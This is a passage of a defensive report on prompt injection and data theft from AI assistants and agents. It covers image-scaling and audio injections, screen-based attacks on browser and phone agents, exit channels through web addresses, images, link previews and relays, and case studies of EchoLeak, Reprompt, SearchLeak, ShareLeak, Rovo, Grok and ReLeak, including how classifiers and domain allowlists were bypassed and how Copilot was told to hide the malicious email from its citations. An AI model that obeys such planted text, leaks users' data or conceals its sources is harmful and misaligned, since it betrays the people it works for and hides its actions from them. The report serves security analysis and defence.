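The researchers then prepared recordings on their own computers and used them against voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure. The agents ran searches, downloaded files and emailed out users' information. Both companies have published audio models closely related to their commercial ones, so an attacker can optimise recordings on the open models. Keeping a service closed protects it less if its developer has released a similar model.

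### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Many products shrink large pictures before the model receives them. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that this step can create an instruction that was not visible in the original. The firm explains that each pixel in the small picture comes from several pixels in the large one, some of which count more than others. An attacker can alter only the pixels that count most.

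Suppose the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so each block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes one pixel. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and every pixel in a dark corner of the picture has a brightness of 30. The attacker raises one pixel in a block to 230. The block's average brightness rises only to (15 × 30 + 230) ÷ 16 = 42.5, so it still looks dark at full size. Nearest neighbour, the simplest way to shrink a picture, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. If it keeps the altered pixel, the small picture has a brightness of 230 at that point, while an unaltered block next to it stays at 30. By choosing which blocks to alter, the attacker can draw dark letters on a bright background that appear only in the small picture.

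Other methods blend the pixels, which weakens the effect without removing it. In one common version of bicubic interpolation, the block's four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.32, and the other 12 have weights close to zero. Raising the four central pixels from 30 to 80 again lifts the block's average by 12.5, but the pixel in the small picture goes from 30 to about 93.

The attacker needs to know how the product shrinks pictures, but doesn't need access to the model. Trail of Bits identified each product's method by submitting test images, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions. A picture made for one method may fail on a product that uses another, and the attack cannot work if the product does not resize the picture. The user has little chance of noticing the attack. For example, Vertex AI Studio, a Google tool for developers, displayed the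 original picture while the model received the smaller one.

The attack worked on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a command window. A harmless-looking picture made it email the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's address. The researchers had connected the agent to Zapier, a service that links applications, using a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or, if they must shrink a picture, show the user exactly what the model will receive.

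Microphones can also pick up instructions that people in the room can't hear. In one method that Liu, Li and colleagues tested, the attacker shifts speech to frequencies above 20 kHz, beyond the range of human hearing, and distortion in the microphone brings it back into the audible range. This was the most successful of their ten methods, with an average success rate of 82% across the 11 models, but in physical tests inaudible attacks weakened noticeably with distance.

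### Screens that agents read as they work

A computer-use agent takes new screenshots throughout a task, so an attacker can reach it through anything that appears on the screen. An advertisement, a product listing or a message may be enough, and the attacker does not need to know which model the agent uses. A person watching the screen could usually see the injected content, but people use agents largely so that they don't have to watch.

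*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Each page contained a visible pop-up, chat message or email with instructions for the agent to do something the user had not requested. About three-quarters of the cases involved leaking private data. Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, completed the attacker's task in 17% of cases on the BBC pages and 46% on Messenger. The rates for the other three services fell in between.

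The researchers also tested browser-use agents, which work only inside a web browser. These did much worse on the shopping, travel and news pages, and with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 100% of the attacks on Amazon succeeded. These agents also read the page's HTML, so the injected words reached them as text as well as pixels, and they lacked the extra protection that Anthropic builds into its computer-use agent. The 100% figure therefore reflects the vulnerability of the whole setup and is little evidence of how well attacks work through images alone.

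The pop-ups in VPI-Bench stated what the attacker wanted, but those in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked like ordinary web pop-ups, such as a check that the visitor is human or a notice that a login has expired. The button led to an unwanted download, a fake login page or a page asking for permissions. Its destination was in the HTML but not visible in the screenshot, so a filter that checked only the screenshot could miss the danger, just as a text filter misses words in an image. This is close to ordinary phishing, since a hurried person might click the same button.

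Zhang and colleagues made 360 such pages, half for computer-use agents and half for browser-use agents. With no defence, agents running on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed the harmful step in about 90% of runs. Typing anything into the fake login form counted as completing the step. The researchers then had a second model rewrite the pop-ups using feedback from each defence, and the average success rate against the defended agents was 92%. The rewritten pages also worked on two other open models, at average rates between 84% and 95%. After the researchers retrained one detector on the original pages, it stopped all of those attacks, but it also wrongly flagged 39% to 77% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups.

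*MIRAGE* (2026) tests phone agents with attacks placed in content that an app's users can post. All five agents were vulnerable across ten apps. How realistic a fake looked did not predict whether it would work, so a filter for badly made images would not reliably separate attacks from normal screens. The study measured the agents' first wrong action, not the harm that might have followed.

These screen benchmarks all used imitation sites or prepared screens, though VPI-Bench ran commercial models on them. The attack on Comet is stronger evidence that screenshots can carry instructions into a deployed browser.

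The user's request also affects the risk. Cao and colleagues found that an email agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when replying to emails, but in only 17% when summarising them. They think an injected task seems more plausible when it resembles the legitimate one, and an agent answering email is already writing and sending messages.

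## How an agent sends data to an attacker

The bookkeeper's assistant leaked the payroll file by email, but an agent that can't send email may still leak data in other ways. For example, if it can show a web image in its answer, it can pass a password to whoever runs the server that hosts the image.

### Why ordinary products have all three conditions

The invoice attack needs all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and outside communication. If the assistant read only files written by the firm's own staff, the attacker would have no way to instruct it. If it could read invoices and send email but couldn't open private files, it would have no private data to send. If its output never left the bookkeeper's screen, the payroll would not reach the attacker, though the planted line could still corrupt her ledger entry.

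People buy assistants for work that needs all three conditions. To answer a customer's complaint, an assistant has to read an outsider's message, look up the customer's account and send a reply. Microsoft (2026) notes that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, can draft and send email, create documents and update calendars. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, points out that Copilot meets two of the conditions by default, because it reads the user's private files alongside emails and shared documents from other people.

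A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is the official MCP connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Through it, an agent could read public problem reports that anyone can file, access private code, and publish proposed changes. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. Each supplier's tool may be safe on its own, but the supplier can't see which other tools the user has combined it with.

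### How much fits in a web address

Many of these leaks use only a web address. When a browser or an agent requests a page, it sends the server the full address, including any text after the site's name, and websites commonly log the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting an address with private data in it, then read the data in the log. The data leaks even if the server returns nothing, such as when the address is for an image that doesn't exist.

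Suppose the address is 2,000 characters long. The attacker's instructions can tell the model to write the data in base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 common characters. Each character carries 6 bits, and a byte is 8 bits:

2,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 1,500 bytes

If the site's name and other fixed parts take up 40 characters, 1,470 bytes remain. Plain English needs about one byte per character, so that is enough for an email of around 250 words or ninety 16-character passwords. It could instead hold the names and salaries of 49 employees, at 30 bytes per employee.

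Conventional data-loss monitoring flags unusually large transfers and recognisable content, such as card numbers or files labelled confidential. If a firm set an alarm at 10 megabytes, an agent could make about 6,800 of these requests before triggering it. A search could also miss card numbers encoded in base64, because the monitoring software would have to decode the address first.

Stealing a one-gigabyte database this way would take about 680,000 requests, enough that somebody should notice. But a small leak can lead to a larger one. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that could leak download links for files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. The links didn't require a login, so an attacker who received one could download the file.

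### Who makes the final request

Exit channels differ in who or what makes the request that carries the data out, and that determines which control can stop it.

| Final request made by | Typical exit | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | A remote image or a link preview | Open the answer or message, at most |
| The user | A link with data in its address | Click it |
| The agent | A web fetch, search, email or public post | Nothing, unless the product asks for approval |
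| Code the agent runs | A script or package with network access | Nothing, or approve a command |

An agent can leak data through the chat interface itself. Chat models usually format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which an image is written as a caption and a web address. The planted instruction tells the model to include an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. When the chat window displays the answer, the user's browser requests the image and so sends the data to the attacker. Because the model has only written text, a log of tool calls would not show the leak.

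Link previews can leak data in much the same way. Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a chat to show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) relayed Rehberger's warning that a chatbot with access to private data could leak it by posting a link, and noted that apps can switch off previews for their messages in Slack. The security firm PromptArmor later found that OpenClaw was exposed to this attack by default when used through Telegram.

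In the Copilot Cowork leak, the agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Although the messages never went to a stranger, they could contain remote images, and opening one sent the data to the attacker.

**The user.** If the interface doesn't load images, the model can offer a link instead, perhaps labelled as the source of its answer. The data leaves only if the user clicks, but people have some reason to trust a link from their own assistant. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that avoided the need for a click by putting the address in an image instead of a link.

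An agent with a tool for opening web pages can request the attacker's address itself. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes this in Rovo, an agent from the workplace software company Atlassian. Rovo opened addresses it had composed, even when an organisation had disabled web search, because that setting did not remove the tool for opening search results.

Tools built for other purposes can also leak data. The search tool in Notion's agent accepted a web address as a query, so an attacker could have the agent "search" for an address that contained a client list. Microsoft (2025) describes a covert channel in which the attacker can see only whether the agent called a tool. Each call or absence of a call conveys one bit. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so 20 bits would be enough to send it.

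An agent that can run commands can send data over any network connection its computer allows. SC Media reports that the security firm Tracebit got Gemini CLI to send out environment variables, settings that often include passwords and keys. Tracebit hid instructions in a software licence that told the agent to begin with a harmless text search, which users were likely to approve permanently, and to add the harmful commands after a long run of blank space. Google fixed the flaw in July 2025, four weeks after Tracebit reported it.

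The agent may not see the code that leaks the data. Willison gives the example of instructions that tell an agent to run a package to fetch some files before it tests a program. The command looks routine, but the package could send out everything it can read.

### Why the access looks legitimate

The payroll theft breaks no access rule. Microsoft explains that Copilot works on the user's behalf and can open only what that user may open, which limits an attacker to the same material. This limit protects the firm's other records if the victim is a new apprentice, but it does much less if the victim runs the payroll. *SearchLeak* (2026), an account of another Copilot flaw by the security firm Varonis, says the attacker in effect inherits the victim's access without logging in.

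This is the confused deputy problem that David C compared to prompt injection. The term comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder that held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the user didn't.

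The compiler could have avoided this by checking whether the user had permission to write to the file. The same check doesn't help the bookkeeper, because she is the user and is allowed to read the payroll. The thief has no account, and the assistant makes every request under the bookkeeper's. To detect the theft, the software would need a record that a stranger's text had prompted the request, and access permissions don't include that.

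An investigator will therefore find that an authorised user opened a file they had permission to open. In the Rovo attack, a user who later reopened the chat saw the suggested ticket updates she had asked for and no sign that any data had been sent out.

### How permitted addresses fail

Neither the model's obedience to its instructions nor the user's permissions can be relied on to prevent data theft, so most fixes restrict the agent's ability to send data out. Embrace The Red considers this ability the only part of the trifecta that Copilot's maker can realistically restrict. Willison thinks it is usually the easiest part to remove without making the product much less useful.

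A common control is a content security policy, which limits the domains from which a browser may load a page's images and other material. Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images from arbitrary sites. Many agents apply a similar list of permitted domains to their web tools or to code they run. These lists only restrict which server receives the request first, so an attacker may still be able to get the data from a permitted server.

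SearchLeak did this through Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Copilot's policy let the browser load images from Bing, which has a feature that searches for pictures similar to one at a given address. The planted instruction made Copilot write an image address that pointed to this feature and included a second address, which was on the attacker's server and contained the stolen data. When the browser requested the image from Bing, Bing's servers fetched the second address. The policy didn't block that request because it applies only to the user's browser. EchoLeak had used a preview service in Microsoft Teams as a relay in the same way.

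OpenAI notes that many legitimate websites can redirect visitors to other sites, so a check of only the first domain may approve a link that leads to an attacker's site.

Sometimes the attacker can use a service the agent is allowed to contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed its code to contact only certain domains by default, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor gave the agent a key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. Antigravity, Google's coding product, has a browser tool whose default list of allowed domains included a public service where anyone can create a page that logs incoming requests.

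Lists of trusted domains can also go out of date. Salesforce's list for Agentforce still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and received sales contacts' email addresses in their server logs. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted domains.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI responds to these weaknesses by checking the whole address. A separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, explores the public web and records the addresses it finds in an index. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in that index. An address that ends with the bookkeeper's payroll data would not be in the index, so the agent must try another site or the user sees a warning.

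According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger reported the image leak in early 2023 and OpenAI added its first check that December. Rehberger later found ways around the check and places where OpenAI had not applied it, including the iPhone and Mac apps. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025 and described the current design in January 2026.

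Information can still leak through the choice of address. An attacker could publish 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, and wait for the index to record them. The planted instruction then tells the agent to spell out a secret by visiting the matching pages. Each visit conveys log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits, compared with nearly 12,000 bits in the base64 example, so the method is adequate for stealing a security code but poorly suited to a payroll. Requests may also arrive out of order, and repeated letters may be lost if the browser reuses a saved copy of a page. Rehberger suggests making the attack even harder by stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session.

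Ayush Paul used a similar method against Claude in 2026. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul built a site with instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and each page supplied the links for the next letter. By following them, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

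### Blocking images, asking the user and cutting off the network

A product can also block all remote images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says Gemini does this and uses Google's list of unsafe websites to remove suspicious links from its answers. Google concluded that EchoLeak's image method would not work on Gemini. But Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how the security firm extracted data through Gemini's browsing tool, which the image and link protections did not cover. Google has since blocked that route.

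Such a check can also fail if it runs too late. Microsoft's software turned any image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. In SearchLeak, the browser requested the image while the answer was still appearing on the screen. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and Varonis advises developers to clean each piece of output before displaying it.

Vendors often ask the user to approve actions that the product can't simply block. Microsoft requires approval before Copilot sends an email, though Copilot Cowork sent messages to the user's own inbox without it. Google asks the user to confirm some risky actions. OpenAI's Safe Url checks outgoing requests for information from the conversation. If it finds any, the software blocks the request or shows the user exactly what it would send, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).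 Showing the data is more useful than asking whether the user trusts a website, because a bookkeeper, for example, would probably recognise her own payroll.

Approval requests work only if people pay attention to them. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. OpenAI also warns that people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through them.

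Once someone discovers a new attack, vendors can change fixed rules like these faster than they can retrain a model. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google keeps its rules on confirmations, web addresses and combinations of tools in one central system, so that staff can respond to an attack by changing a setting.

OpenAI's strictest control, Lockdown Mode, blocks many of the ways an agent can send data out. It became available to personal accounts in June 2026. Web browsing uses saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also disables the agent and deep research features, and may stop ChatGPT from showing images in ordinary answers. Willison approves of the design because it doesn't rely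 on a model to recognise an attack, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode doesn't remove planted instructions, so a document can still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Designs that restrict the whole agent after it reads untrusted content are also meant to limit that kind of damage. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that data could still leave through connected apps, which an organisation's administrators control separately. It advises administrators not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

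## EchoLeak and later flaws in office assistants

EchoLeak, the attack that used a preview service in Microsoft Teams as a relay, started with an email that the victim never had to open. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and it was later assigned the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Aim Labs published each step, so readers can follow the attack from the inbox to the attacker's server and see which safeguard failed at each point.

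### How the email got into Copilot's context

Only a company's own staff can use its Copilot, but outsiders can get text into it by emailing them, because Copilot searches staff mailboxes. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that when a user asks a question, Copilot searches that person's mail, files, internal websites and Teams chats and adds to its context whatever seems relevant. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

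The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft uses to catch injected instructions. The researchers got past it by addressing the instructions to the email's recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Colleagues and suppliers often send requests like that, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would probably block a lot of genuine mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train such classifiers on.

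The email also had to turn up when the user asked Copilot something. Ravia did not know how Copilot's search worked, but assumed for simplicity that it compared vectors. Software of this kind turns the question into a vector a and each stored passage into a vector b, and retrieves the passages most similar to the question. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

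A short email has a single vector, so only a few questions will come close to it. The researchers instead wrote a long email, which the software would split into passages, each with its own vector. They presented the passages as guides to subjects that employees often ask about, such as joining the company or taking leave, and put the same instructions in every one. If each guide matched a different 3% of the questions staff ask, 20 guides would bring the instructions into the context after 60% of questions.

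Aim Labs calls this "RAG spraying". It also tried a subtler version that changed scattered characters in a passage. A language model should still understand the altered text, but in one of OpenAI's vector models its similarity to the original fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". To use this against Copilot, the researchers would have needed to know its vector model, but the plain guides worked well enough without that knowledge.

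### How the data got out

According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot could not send email by itself at the time, so the data had to leave through its answer. The planted instructions were to pick the most sensitive information in the context and put it in a web address.

Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual Markdown syntax for links. The researchers used a less common notation that the filter missed, which let them steal data if the victim clicked the link. The filter had the same gap for images, which a browser requests without a click.

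The browser still blocked the image, because Microsoft's content security policy allowed images only from approved domains. The researchers searched those domains for a service that would fetch another address. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams preview service worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams forwarded the request, with the stolen data in the address, to the attacker's server.

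The researchers also wrote in the email that its "recipient" should never refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken image or link. The victim would have had no sign that it was connected to the email.

Ravia says the attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including earlier messages in the chat and any documents Copilot had fetched. So the data an attacker got depended on what the user was working on. If Copilot retrieved the attacker's email during a conversation about quarterly results, the attack could expose those results, but a question about holiday rules might expose little of value.

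### The fix and the missing victims

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft made a first round of repairs in April and completed the fix in May. Aim Labs and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Its advisory, quoted in RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

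Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but doesn't say how the company checked. Microsoft was much better placed to check than its customers, because the data had to pass through its Teams service. A customer's only evidence would have been an unread email and an answer that didn't cite it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Copilot was in production, but only the researchers who reported the flaw are known to have exploited it, so EchoLeak is a demonstrated attack with no reported malicious use.

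Its novelty is also disputed. Zenity Labs, part of another security company, argues that researchers had known the techniques behind EchoLeak for 12 to 24 months, and cites Johann Rehberger's earlier work on stealing data through images in Bing Chat. Ravia's case for calling EchoLeak a first is narrower than the headlines suggested. Earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or let the attacker take only a restricted kind of data, and EchoLeak had neither limit.

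### A disputed name for the flaw

Aim Labs called the central step a large language model (LLM) scope violation. Ravia defines this as an attack in which instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, a stranger emailed instructions for the assistant to search other documents for a secret. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

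Ravia agrees that EchoLeak is best classified as indirect prompt injection, but thinks that category is too broad to help build defences. He gives the example of buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once programmers had a separate name for overflows in the part of memory called the stack, they could design a specific protection, the stack canary, which makes most of those overflows impossible to exploit.

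In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary that borrows the title of Ravia's article, Willison (2025) sees no new pattern and no need for a new term. He considers EchoLeak another result of models' inability to take into account where their tokens came from. Aim also had a commercial reason to prefer a new category, since Ravia's article ends by offering a product that protects against scope violations.

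The term does separate data theft from injections that only distort an answer, such as the hidden text in the CV. But the comparison with stack canaries holds only if software can detect a violation, and the software still has no record of whose text prompted a request.

### What the victim still has to do

Although EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, it worked only if the victim used Copilot, asked something that made Copilot retrieve the planted email, and viewed the answer in an interface that loaded images. The attacker could make retrieval more likely but could not choose when it happened.

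Discoverers apply the label "zero-click" loosely. PromptArmor uses it for its attack on Atlassian's Rovo, although the victim uploads the malicious file in the demonstration. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) uses it for an attack that starts when someone asks Grok, xAI's chatbot, to summarise a web page. Varonis' *Reprompt*, by contrast, describes an attack that needs one click but, unlike EchoLeak, doesn't need the victim to type a question. The user actions listed in the table below are a better basis for comparing these cases than the label.

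| Case and product | Entry | Data reached | Exit | What the user does | Vendor's response | Known abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Anything in the context | Image relayed through Teams | Asks a question that retrieves the email | Fixed in May 2025 | None; Microsoft says no customers were affected |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Prompt inside a Microsoft link | Name, location, past chats | Copilot's own web requests | Clicks the link | Patched in January 2026 | None reported |
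| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | Comment in a form | Sensitive information available to the agent | Transfer to the attacker's server | Nothing | Fixed; CVE published in January 2026 | None; Microsoft lists it as not exploited |
| SearchLeak, Copilot Enterprise Search | Prompt inside a Microsoft link | Emails, meetings, company files | Image relayed through Bing | Clicks the link | Fixed by mid-June 2026 | None reported |
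| Rovo, Atlassian | Uploaded file | Work tickets and internal documents | Tool for opening web pages | Uploads the file and makes a request | Acknowledged the report; not fixed by August 2026 | None reported |
| Grok, xAI | Web page | Chat history | Tool with internet access | Asks for a summary | Not fixed by 19 August 2026 | None reported |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Confidential work email | Image address, saved file link or code | Makes a request that retrieves the email | Fixed from September to November 2026 | None known to the discoverers |

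### Links that contain a prompt

Reprompt (CVE-2026-24307) and SearchLeak both exploited a feature that lets a Copilot web address include a question, which Copilot answers as soon as the page opens. If an attacker writes the question, one click on a genuine Microsoft link runs it as a prompt in the victim's account.

Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. As safeguards, Copilot usually required a reason to open a web address and could remove sensitive data from the address first. Researchers at Varonis gave it a pretext for opening the address. The check for sensitive data covered only the first request, so they told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but left it in the second.

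The attacker's server then answered each request with a new instruction. It could request the user's name, then their city, then a summary of their last conversation, and base later questions on earlier answers. The exchange continued after the victim closed the tab. The original link would show an investigator how the attack began but not what data it took, because the later instructions came from the server. BeyondMachines reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw on 31 August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026.

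Varonis reported in June 2026 that the same entry point also worked on the business version of Copilot. Its researchers say this surprised them because they had expected stronger safeguards there. The attack, called SearchLeak, used a prompt that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line in an image address. Many services put login codes in subject lines, and a fresh code can let an attacker into another account. Varonis says the same access extended to calendars, shared files and other indexed company material. Microsoft rated the flaw critical.

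A third case followed in August. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another chain found by Varonis, which combined malicious links with poisoned memory. Microsoft patched this flaw on its servers as well.

### A form that anyone can fill in

Companies use Copilot Studio to build their own agents, some of which process whatever people type into a form. ShareLeak, a flaw found by Capsule Security, let an attacker put instructions for the agent in a form field. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that these instructions could override the agent's intended purpose and make it send data to an attacker's server. Capsule found a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, which attackers could exploit through a public sales enquiry form.

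This attack requires no action from employees because the agent starts work when a form arrives. Microsoft's entry for ShareLeak, given in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), lists no required user interaction, an official fix and the status "Not Exploited".

This was at least the second such flaw in agents built with Copilot Studio. In July 2025, Zenity Labs copied the design of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with the tool. An email containing planted instructions made the copy reply with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls the finding sobering, but also expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped.

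### Two reports without a fix

Rovo works across Atlassian's products, including Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds internal documents. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user found a guide to organising tasks, uploaded it and asked Rovo to tidy up the team's Jira tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide made Rovo add data from tickets and documents to an attacker's web address and then open that address, sending the data to the attacker. PromptArmor says the attack doesn't require an upload, because a support ticket written by an outsider could contain the same instructions. Rovo also displayed remote images, which gave an attacker another way to extract data.

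PromptArmor reported this to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the firm, then did not respond to several follow-ups over more than two months. PromptArmor published its findings in August while the flaw was still open.

The attack on Grok encrypted its instructions so that a text filter would find only meaningless characters. Grok can run programs, and the page instructed it to decrypt the text, so the instructions appeared as the output of Grok's own code. Adversa argues that the model gives more weight to such output than to text from a web page. As a result, asking Grok to summarise a page could send the user's chat history to the attacker. Adversa told xAI in June 2026 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. It used the same technique on Google's Gemini to produce content the model would normally refuse, though with much less success by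 August than in June.

Aim, Varonis, PromptArmor and Adversa all sell security products, so they benefit when a flaw sounds new and alarming. This is more reason to doubt how they describe the flaws than to doubt what they found. For the Microsoft cases, the fixes and CVE entries confirm that the flaws were real. For Rovo and Grok, the only evidence that the attacks work comes from their discoverers.

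### The same routes again

On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, renamed Cato AI Labs after it moved to the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. Like EchoLeak, they began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while handling an ordinary request. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. The code ran in a restricted environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic but didn't.

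Microsoft fixed the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers. Anyone counting attacks from headlines would have included this one, although no real attack has been reported.

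Leaks through image requests show most clearly how narrow the earlier fixes were. When Aim Labs published EchoLeak in June 2025, it listed the 29 different domains from which Copilot could load images, including Bing. SearchLeak used Bing as its relay a year later. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that one of the new attacks also sent its image request through Bing, and Microsoft closed none of the three paths until three months after Varonis had published SearchLeak. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), published in May, describes how Copilot Cowork had also leaked data through images in emails.

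Copilot Studio has a similar history. Microsoft released a fix for Zenity's 2025 attack within two months. But according to an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that had learned to recognise that particular malicious text, and other wordings might still work. The later ShareLeak attack got instructions into Copilot Studio agents through a form instead of an email.

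Microsoft's fixes stopped the attacks they were written for, but researchers kept finding related paths, sometimes through a feature they had already used. The Cato team, quoted in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), concluded that "too little progress has been made." These cases can't show how many other attempts failed, since researchers seldom publish attacks that don't work. Copilot's image handling may have become harder to attack even though four attacks on it succeeded.

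### Which link was cheapest to remove

Varonis observes that SearchLeak needed every part of its chain. A vendor could therefore have stopped that attack by removing whichever part users would miss least.

Updating a classifier barely inconveniences users, but attackers can reword their emails with just as little effort. Keeping outsiders' emails out of Copilot's context would have stopped EchoLeak and ReLeak at the start. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added an option to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some settings, and they accept that this restriction makes the product less useful.

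The simplest defense against the attacks that arrived in a link was probably for Copilot to place the link's question in its search box and wait for the user to press Enter. This would add one keystroke and give the user a chance to notice a long, strange request, although some people would press Enter anyway. Varonis advises users to read any prompt that a link has filled in before they run it, which they can do only if the product doesn't run it automatically.

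EchoLeak sent data out through a remote image, which was loaded through a relay on Microsoft's list of approved domains. Microsoft could remove relays from the list one at a time. This would affect almost no one, but the attacker could still use the rest of the list. If the assistant refused to load any web image in an answer, users would lose a few illustrations, but the attacker could no longer use any relay to load one. Google had already done this in Gemini.

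That measure would have stopped EchoLeak and SearchLeak, but not Reprompt or the main attack on Rovo, in which the assistant itself opened the attacker's address. It would have blocked only one of ReLeak's three routes for sending data out.

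## Flaws in coding agents, browser agents and tool connectors

Microsoft 365 Copilot and the other office assistants mostly read documents and wrote answers. A coding agent can also edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, and a browser agent can click and type on websites where its user is logged in. Connectors let one agent work across several services.

The access these agents have puts credentials within an attacker's reach. Developers often keep the keys to their company's servers as ordinary files on their own machines, and a misled coding agent can open those files as easily as it opens source code. A browser agent doesn't need to find a password if the user has already logged in to a mailbox, because the site accepts requests from that browser.

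Text in one service can also direct an agent's actions in another. Browsers have a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading the user's data on another. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, point out that this policy is effectively useless here, because the agent opens both sites with the user's full privileges.

### A public issue that led to private code

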